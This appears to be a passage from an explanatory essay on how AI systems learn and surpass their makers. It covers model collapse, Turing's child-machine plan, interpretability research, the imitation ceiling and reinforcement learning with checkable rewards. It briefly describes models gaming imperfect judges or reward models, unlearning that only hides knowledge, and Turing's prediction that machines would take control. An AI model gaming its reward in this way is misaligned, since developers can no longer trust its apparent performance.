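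Epiplexity does not measure intelligence either. Finzi and colleagues warn that a model can absorb a lot of structure irrelevant to a given task. In another experiment with rule 54, they let a model work through the intermediate rows instead of going straight to the last one. With enough computing power, this model suddenly began to outperform the one that skipped those rows, and its epiplexity fell sharply at the same time. It had probably found the simple underlying rule.

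### A language model trained on its own output

The most direct recent attempt to apply these limits to today's systems is by Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*. Zenil considers a language model that produces text, a new model that learns from that text, and so on for many rounds. In each round $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the training data is fresh and comes from the real world, and the rest comes from the previous model:

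$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\, Q_t$$

$P$ is the distribution of real data, $Q_t$ is the distribution of the current model's output, and $P'_t$ is the mixture that the next model learns from. Zenil asks what happens if $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, as it would if the system came to rely entirely on its own output.

One problem is a loss of variety. Suppose a model uses 100 phrases equally often and writes a sample of 100 phrases. On average, only about 63 different phrases will appear. If each new model learns exactly what is in the previous model's sample, the other 37 or so will never return, and eventually only one phrase will be left. Zenil states this as a theorem in which the model's entropy falls on average in every round if the model is flexible enough to fit its sample too closely.

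The other problem is drift. Each round adds a small random error, and without fresh data nothing corrects it. The errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the typical error after 100 rounds is about ten times as large as after one.

Zenil adds an argument from the data-processing inequality. In a closed loop, each model learns about the world only through the model before it, so it cannot have more information about the world than that model had. Zenil concludes that intelligence cannot grow in such a loop.

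The mathematics supports only the narrower conclusion that a closed loop of this kind cannot discover new facts about the world and will probably lose some it started with. Low entropy does not imply low intelligence, since learning to play a game well can reduce entropy. In the Nim position above, a player who picks any of the twelve moves at random has an entropy of about 3.6 bits, while a perfect player always picks the same winning move and has an entropy of zero.

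Zenil's loop does not test whether its outputs are right. If it copied Nim moves without checking who won, it would eventually settle on one move, which would have only one chance in twelve of being the right one. Checking who won would let it keep the moves that lead to wins. Zenil accepts that AlphaZero improves in this way without outside data, because the rules of the game determine the winner without error. The impossibility results do not apply where a formal system that a computer can run determines what is true, as in much of mathematics and programming.

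Outside such fields, Zenil sees two difficulties. If the judge is itself a trained model, it can deteriorate in the same way as the model it judges. If the judge is a fixed rule of thumb, the model may learn to satisfy the rule without doing the task well.

Zenil says that an escape requires a permanent supply of real data, not just an initial one. A small share can be enough in the ideal case, where the model can reproduce any distribution exactly. If a tenth of the data in each round is fresh real data, the gap between the model and reality shrinks by a tenth each round, to about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

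Zenil also wants systems that look for the mechanism behind their data. They would search for short programs that could have produced the data, obey known rules such as physical laws, and use experiments to find out what causes what. According to Zenil, a neural network could in principle learn to search for programs, but training it to predict the next word does not guarantee that it will.

These methods might well help, but Zenil is wrong to suggest that searching for programs escapes the data-processing inequality, which covers every kind of computation. A search for short programs can make better use of the data, but only experiments and other new observations can add information about the world. Ordinary language models can also use experimental results if someone supplies them.

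A judge also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. The witness to the coin toss was wrong one time in ten, and each report still carried about half a bit of information. Occasional random errors slow a learner down, because it needs more verdicts to be sure of anything. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because a model can learn to exploit them and more verdicts from the same judge won't correct them.

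## Starting a learner instead of designing a mind

The limits from information theory do not rule out a machine that takes in new data and can check its attempts. Between 1948 and 1951, Turing worked out how people might build such a machine and educate it until it had something like an adult mind. His plan is the original case of seeding, and much of it resembles how companies now train AI systems.

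### What counts as seeding

A learning system moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule:

$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, e_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the system's state after $t$ steps, $e_t$ is the experience it gets at that step, and $U$ is the learning rule. MENACE's state is the beads in its boxes, its experiences are games, and its rule sets how many beads to add or remove. A neural network's state is its parameters, its experiences are pieces of data, and its rule is usually gradient descent. A maker seeds a system by specifying the starting state $s_0$ and the rule $U$, and the process produces the later states, whereas a maker who designs a finished mind has to write the final state directly.

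This division also settles Turing's puzzle about how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules should already describe everything the machine will ever do. He answered that learning changes only temporary rules, and he compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States. In the notation above, learning changes $s$ while $U$ stays fixed.

Makers usually choose many of the experiences too, which makes it harder to separate starting a learner from designing a mind. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing warned that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that it automatically developed a structure someone had already decided on. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. Michie would have cheated in this sense if he had worked out the best move for every position and then staged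 games until each box held only the beads he wanted.

As a safeguard, Turing split the work between two people. A schoolmaster teaches the machine but may not learn how it works in detail. A mechanic keeps it running and can return it to an earlier state after a suspected fault, but takes no part in the lessons. The schoolmaster can teach everything he knows without cheating, because he has no plan for the machine's internal structure.

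### Unorganised machines

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot traces the history of the idea in *Child machines*. Turing said in 1947 that people wanted a machine that could learn from experience. The next year he described *unorganised machines*, which an engineer would put together largely at random from standard parts. He suspected that an infant's cortex is such a machine, and that training organises it into a universal machine or something close to one. A universal machine can run any program.

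Some of Turing's unorganised machines were networks of simple units, which Proudfoot considers the first example of computing with neural networks. Turing claimed that training could turn a large enough network of one type, the B-type, into a universal machine. Simulating such a network would have taken more computing power than he had.

Turing did try to teach another kind, the P-type, which starts with an incomplete program. When the machine reaches a gap, it inserts a tentative instruction. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancels the tentative instructions, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing had no suitable computer, so he had to work through the steps by hand. He found the results disappointing. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. His method, which included leaving the pain signal on while the machine ran, was also not much like teaching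 a child.

The P-type also had little chance to correct mistakes, because an instruction that survived until the next pleasure signal became permanent. Gradient descent changes each number only slightly at each step, so later examples can correct an early mistake.

Michie got the idea directly from Turing, and MENACE was one of the results. The two had discussed child machines with the mathematician Jack Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War.

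### Sixty workers for fifty years

In his 1950 paper, Turing estimated how long it would take to write an adult mind by hand. His target was a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he would have been surprised if it needed more than a billion binary digits of storage. That is about half of what he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he proposed sixty workers and fifty years:

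$$60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion}$$

The calculation holds only if nobody takes a day off or throws any work away. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

By the same calculation, the sixty workers would need about 730 years to type in a modern network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 binary digits each. The largest models have more than a thousand times as many parameters. The harder problem is that nobody would know which numbers to type.

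Turing attributed an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested that programmers write a program for a child's mind instead, and then teach it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that something similar would be easy to program. As a first estimate, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

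Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because survival is a slow test of what works. The experimenter also need not wait for a lucky mutation, since an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

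Turing's plan therefore has two searches, one inside the other. Education changes the machine's state, while the experimenter looks for a better starting state and learning rule.

### What rewards can teach

The machine Turing described in 1951 has two keys for a schoolmaster to press, one for pleasure and one for pain. Pleasure makes the machine more likely to repeat what it did shortly before, and pain makes it less likely. Later the machine learns to recognise signs of either, such as the schoolmaster's anger, so he needs the pain key less often.

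A pupil taught only through rewards and punishments would learn slowly. Turing wrote that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He expected that a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The poem's opening line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. If the pupil begins with every letter equally likely, each one takes $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7, bits. The pupil would therefore need about 127 yes-or-no answers to learn a line that a teacher could read aloud in two seconds.

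So Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give orders in some language. The teacher would use rewards to train the machine to obey the orders, then do the rest of the teaching through orders.

Rewards also carry little information in modern training. Marking a long answer right or wrong gives a model at most one bit of information, however many steps the answer took. When a model learns to predict text, the correct next word can give it up to 15.6 bits if there are 50,000 words to choose from, and it gets this feedback on every word. This is one reason to train a model on a lot of text before training it with rewards.

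### How far Turing expected the pupil to go

Turing hoped that learning would snowball, with each thing the machine learned making the next easier. He pictured the machine becoming like a pupil who had learned much from his master but had added much more by his own work. In 1950 he wrote only that machines might eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. A year later he argued that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

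These are reasons to think that machines could keep what they learn and build on it for longer than a person can. They don't show that the schoolmaster's lessons would teach a machine enough for it to add much of its own, and Turing's experiments with the P-type had given him no evidence of that. He admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments.

### The plan and present practice

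Each part of Turing's plan has a rough counterpart in language model training. *Architecture* here means the fixed form of the network's calculation, and *fine-tuning* means further training on a smaller set of examples that people chose or wrote for the purpose.

| Turing's plan | Closest counterpart today |
|---|---|
| Initial state of the mind | The architecture, with random starting parameters |
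| Other experience | Pre-training text, nearly all of it written for other readers |
| Education | Fine-tuning |
| Rewards and punishments | Reinforcement learning |
| Judgment of the experimenter | Developers compare trained models, then change the architecture, data or method |

The comparison with a child fails in two ways. Evolution has already shaped how a newborn's brain will learn, as it did for Ashby's kitten, so the brain is not a blank notebook. A language model's parameters start out random, so it has much less of this inheritance. But it then trains on the finished work of adults, including textbooks, proofs and computer programs, while no child starts with such material.

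Large models also train on far more words than a child hears. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 130 million by the age of 18. A trillion words, which is less than large models train on, would fill about 7,600 such childhoods. Turing was right that people could write the starting program quite easily, but far too hopeful in thinking that a machine would need only as much education as a child.

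He also misjudged which subjects would be hard. In 1948 he doubted that a machine without a body could learn languages, because learning them seemed to depend too much on senses and movement. Some roboticists later followed his other suggestion and gave their machines bodies. In the 1990s, many people helped train a robot called Cog to reach for objects and play with toys, and its engineers often did not know quite what was going on inside it. A later robot toddler, Diego-san, learned to reach for things and move them to its mouth, as infants do. Language models have learned far more than either robot without anything like a childhood.

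### An argument that the child cannot grow up

In *The Feasibility of Turing’s Child-Machine*, González Fernández (2025) argues that algorithms alone cannot turn a child machine into a thinking adult. Following an algorithm takes no insight, so a drunk man can find his door key by trying each key on the ring without thinking about what he is doing. Adults can also notice that a procedure is pointless, which González Fernández says takes introspection and critical reflection. A machine that has to find two odd numbers that add up to an odd number will search forever, because there are none, and on this view it will never realise why.

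That is true of a program that only adds pairs of numbers. But another program could use only the mechanical rules of algebra to write the two odd numbers as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$, add them to get $2(a+b+1)$, and stop, because the sum is always even.

The example reflects a more general point that González Fernández takes from the physicist Roger Penrose. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Penrose holds that people can see whether programs stop by conscious insight. But this insight would put people ahead of machines only if it worked where every program fails, and nobody has shown that it does. Turing accepted in 1951 that any given machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. But he added that mathematicians make mistakes, and that this is an unavoidable part of their ability to find new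 methods. He expected learning machines to make mistakes too.

The paper also relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for matching symbols. His written replies convince the Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, but he can tell by introspection that he doesn't understand a word. Whatever this shows about understanding, his replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If González Fernández is right, Turing's plan would fail to produce an adult mind in the full sense, but it could still produce a machine that outperforms people at any task judged by the quality of the answers.

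### "Grown" rather than "built"

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built, and Amodei helped to spread it. Amodei does not think AI is unique in this respect, since people also understand snowflakes, economies and the development of the brain in principle but not in detail.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the online supplement to their book, why experts can sound as if they disagree with this. AI engineers write ordinary, readable code, but that code adjusts the model's numbers. An engineer who hears that nobody understands AI may think this refers to the code, which engineers understand well, and be indignant.

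The slogan combines three claims: nobody wrote the mechanisms inside these systems, nobody understands them, and nobody can steer them. Each can be true or false independently of the others. Dog breeders steered the shape of dogs for centuries without writing or understanding their genes. Doctors understand a good deal about the heart, though no person designed it.

### Nobody wrote the mechanisms

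This is the best supported of the three. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave the model Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked it for the next line. They expected it to choose one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they examined the network, they found that it had selected "rabbit" before it began the second line. They had not programmed it to plan rhymes, and they were surprised that it did.

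Amodei gives a simpler example of steps that no programmer wrote. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates a representation of Dallas, then one of Texas, then "Austin".

Human work contributed a great deal to the mechanisms, but this still counts as seeding because the makers left the later state to the learning process. It would still be seeding even if researchers one day understood every part of the result, just as a botanist can explain a leaf without having designed it.

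### Whether anybody understands them

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained network. A natural place to start is the single neuron, which produces a number, its *activation*, that is high for some inputs and low for others. In early work on image models, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and could see that wheels underneath raised the car neurons' activation.

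Other neurons seemed to make no sense. Anthropic (2023) described the standard view at the time, that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model called InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own stores concepts in combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons, where the first and second together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of neurons, and a thousand neurons make 499,500 pairs.

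Researchers then trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the combinations into individual "features". Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. By 2024 and 2025 the method had run into problems. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to text unrelated to religion.

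In 2026 several groups returned to studying single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explaining a model's behaviour took no more of its own neurons than sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much bolder case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for the older view, which Cammarata had helped to establish.

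On this account, the cat and car neuron detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata thinks that many puzzling neurons began by detecting one pattern during training and then came to detect related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected an arbitrary mixture of patterns.

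A model's concepts may also be unfamiliar because it did not learn them as a child does. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, which seem unrelated but are all produced in Italy.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a freely available language model, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The new preliminary estimate for GPT-2 XL, based on a random sample of 500, is that about 70 per cent have one main meaning.

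The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different models, so they are not directly comparable, as Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7 and 70 per cent figures come from the same model, and sampling error is small, since a random sample of 500 should be within about four percentage points of the true figure. The result depends more on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

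Two studies published in November reduce this worry without removing it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict when they would fire, and concluded that neurons are predictable units. But the paper also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata co-wrote it.

The other study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by Shone and Dunlap (2026), comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It looks at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds

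$$a\,w$$

to a running total that the rest of the network reads, where $a$ is its current activation and $w$ is a list of numbers that stays fixed after training. One neuron in a model from Meta fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is a strange mixture. But the tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

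Shone and Dunlap checked such interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

Knowing what single neurons do is far from enough to understand a model. Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that a harmless neuron could be part of something dangerous in combination with others. He imagines the neuron for pointed objects being used with one for socks in a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and real computations use larger groups.

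The parts of a large model are no longer mostly unreadable, but nobody can yet explain how it does most of what it does, though that may change. In 2024, Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* argued that some of a network would probably always resist explanation, and quoted the scientist Stephen Wolfram's suggestion that forcing networks to be understandable would make them much less powerful. Cammarata reports something closer to the opposite, that bigger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. Hyperdimensional has since become more hopeful, and compares AI today to the steam engine, which worked long before thermodynamics could explain it.

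### Whether anybody can steer them

Makers can steer a learner to some extent with fine-tuning and rewards. Turing also thought of a more direct method. His machine would use a random series of 0s and 1s to make some of its choices, and the experimenter could fix ten of those digits. About one machine in 1,024 would get the same ten digits by chance, so he expected at least that share of ordinary machines to develop as well as the one with fixed digits.

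Yudkowsky and Soares think developers steer AI poorly because they don't understand it well. In their view, when people demand a new ability, they get whatever mostly working solution training happens to find, rather than one an engineer chose. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes present practice similarly. Developers train a model, test it, change something they hope will help, and train again, but they cannot see what the model is learning along the way.

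Goodfire wants to replace this guesswork with deliberate control over what a model learns. For example, a model trained on correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate will get better at mathematics, but it will also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's researchers break each training update into parts by measuring how far it pushes the model towards each of many features, which they have already labelled in ordinary words. They can then see which parts concern mathematics and which concern pirates, and try to keep only the mathematics.

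Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns to represent the same thing another way. Goodfire says subtler methods have held up so far but mostly shape fairly simple behaviour. The company's business is interpretability, so it has an interest in being optimistic about this.

Turing expected the experimenter to trace a weakness to its cause and fix it, which developers seldom can do when they cannot see inside their models. Goodfire's proposal would let them do this. Goodfire also shares Turing's complaint that rewards convey far less than a sentence of criticism. It plans to turn a comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" into changes to the relevant parts of the network.

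There is some independent evidence that knowing the parts helps. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap (2026), reports that individual neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need extra training. But makers can easily think they have steered a model when they have not. In the same study, most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

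Better steering does not have to bring back the old objection. Goodfire's method selects among the lessons that the data already offer, so a maker can remove the pirate-speak without knowing the mathematics that the model keeps. Goodfire also denies that it wants to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. The objection might apply to a maker who controlled every lesson, which would be close to what Turing called cheating.

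## How a learner can become better than its teachers

Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote, which gives the old objection a new form. The *imitation ceiling* is the supposed limit that a model trained to copy people can do no better than the people it copies. The argument for it is short:

1. Training pushes a model towards what people would write or do.
2. A model that matched people perfectly would make their mistakes as often as they do.
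3. So at best, this training produces a model as good as the people it copies.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), who built a reasoning model at the Chinese company DeepSeek, accept a version of this. They write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the performance of models that replicate human thinking is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars".

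For a model that copies a crowd, the ceiling can be lower still. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who contribute equally to the training data. If $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, a perfect copy learns the average:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the model then picks its answers with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. A model that perfectly copied one chess grandmaster and nine beginners would play like the grandmaster on about one move in ten.

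### Cancelling out mistakes

The proof fails if the model does not pick its answers with the probabilities it learned. To see why this matters, suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

So the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, it is right about 98 per cent of the time, although no individual has become more accurate.

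A model trained to copy people's answers can give the most common one without anyone counting votes, because its probabilities reflect how often people gave each answer. Suppose 60 per cent of players find the right move in a chess position and 40 per cent make the same blunder. A faithful copy also blunders 40 per cent of the time if it chooses moves at random according to those probabilities, but it always finds the right move there if its operator makes it play the most probable one.

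The setting that controls this is the *temperature*, $\tau$. In its usual form, it changes each learned probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 60 per cent of the time, as people do. This rises to 69 per cent at 0.5 and 98 per cent at 0.1. Lowering the temperature can help even when most players miss the right move. If a third of players find it and the rest are spread across ten bad moves, it is still the most common choice.

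The method fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of them fall into a trap, a model that copies them faithfully still avoids it 40 per cent of the time, but a model at a very low temperature falls into it every time. Training on more players who make the same mistake doesn't help.

Zhang and colleagues call it *transcendence* when a trained model does better than every source of its training data, and they tested for it with chess. They trained separate models on games from Lichess, an online chess site, by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or shown the board. Each model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish and lost any game in which it could not produce a legal move in five attempts.

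At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, the models did not surpass the players they had learned from.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This makes sense for amateur chess, where a player can play reasonably for 30 moves and then lose with one blunder.

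The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. They also found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating cap rose, which leaves less for a vote to correct. The voting argument predicts this result, though three models are not many to base an explanation on. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

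### Using each source where it is strongest

The proof of the ceiling also assumes that every expert contributes equally on every question. Real people tend to write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about cryptography 50 per cent of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each field, both score 70 per cent. If each of them writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field, a faithful copy will be right

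$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86,$$

or 86 per cent of the time, in both fields. It beats both of its sources overall, even at a temperature of 1.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill selection* and test it with simulated experts. The researchers took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Each expert knew some of the facts, held false beliefs about others, and wrote paragraphs about both. The researchers then trained a language model on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences about the facts.

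The first experiment used experts whose errors were independent. When each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts, a model that learned from 100 of them answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly. The experts who knew a fact agreed with one another, while the others gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

They then divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and created specialists, each of whom knew 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts. With enough specialists who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy fell when the specialists wrote more about things they did not know. Variety in the training data therefore helps in this case only if the people who know a subject also write more about it, which is not true of every subject on the internet.

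### Combining what different people know

Some questions have answers that no single source contains. One person may know where Ana was born and another who founded that town, but neither can say who founded Ana's birthplace. A model that learned both facts could work out the answer.

Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts where one expert knew both steps. They asked it two-step questions that needed facts from different experts. It got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in many ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them.

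Its score rose to over 60 per cent when it wrote down the intermediate step, the name of the town, before answering. This splits a question that nobody can answer into two questions, each of which somebody can answer. Abreu and colleagues accept that their account doesn't cover the discovery of entirely new skills. Combining known facts can still produce something valuable, as the attack on HAWK did by combining well-known tools.

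### Learning from the results of games

The imitation ceiling applies only to a learner that imitates. A learner playing a game can instead learn from whether it wins, which the rules decide regardless of how a human would have played. Ashby's chess player was meant to improve this way. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that a draughts program could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote it.

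According to Nautilus, researchers first had the Go program AlphaGo imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs and then had it play against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the imitation and began by placing stones at random. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero improved without a better teacher by learning from its own searches. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. Before each move, the program used both to search through possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner. Later searches started from better suggestions, so they found even better moves.

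AlphaZero extended the method beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) points out that earlier chess programs were already superhuman, but that people had tuned them closely to chess. AlphaZero used one general method for both chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming have something like a final score too. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or run a piece of code and see whether it passes a set of tests. In a common form of this training, a model makes several attempts at a problem. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for how strongly training encourages or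 discourages each attempt:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

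Guo and colleagues used this kind of training on a model that had learned to predict text but had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, far above the human average. It learned to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Choosing its most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

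An earlier version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the finished model outperformed 96.3 per cent of human participants on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. But experts with PhD-level training and access to the web did better than the model on a set of difficult science questions. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025.

Makers can use a check to train a model beyond their own ability because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who looks for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in order needs 23 divisions. Checking that the factors are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication is still easy for a computer, but finding the factors may be impractical.

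In much of a model's training on mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with one that somebody already knew. The model could still learn a better method than that person used, because the program checks only the answer. To train a model on problems that nobody has solved, developers need a way to check answers without already knowing them. A program can check the proposed factors of a number by multiplying them together, and in much of mathematics, a proof checker can test every step of a formal proof.

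### Whether this training adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will probably fail on its first attempt, but has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256.

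The models with the extra training did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because the researchers read the original model's successful solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right and found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

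Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much a model's choices have to change for its score to improve. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10 to 19.3 per cent. They let the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice of the next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at only 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Just making the original model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. The original model could evidently make most of the choices itself, but needed help with a few that affected everything after them.

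*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that a model which becomes better at simple steps can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. For example, suppose a solution needs 200 correct steps in a row, and that success at each step is independent of the others. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises this to 99 per cent, it will succeed about once in seven, so it can solve a problem that was practically out of reach without having learned any new steps.

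Cai and colleagues looked for a way for a model to learn from problems it fails on every attempt. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, showed it a teacher's solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. On average, this raised the share of problems that models could solve in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But some of the new reasoning came from the teacher, so this does not show that a model can get past its limit by itself.

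These experiments used much smaller models than the leading ones. The disagreement also matters less than it may seem for whether a model can surpass its makers. With a reliable check, the makers can run the original model a thousand times and keep any answer that passes. If none of the makers could have found that answer, the model and the check have together surpassed them, even if the model had a small chance of finding it from the start.

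### Where no reliable check exists

No program can verify that an essay is good or a piece of advice is wise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible. When a task can't be made checkable, developers usually train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's preferences and scores the learner's answers. But its scores are approximate, and the learner can find answers that get high scores without being good.

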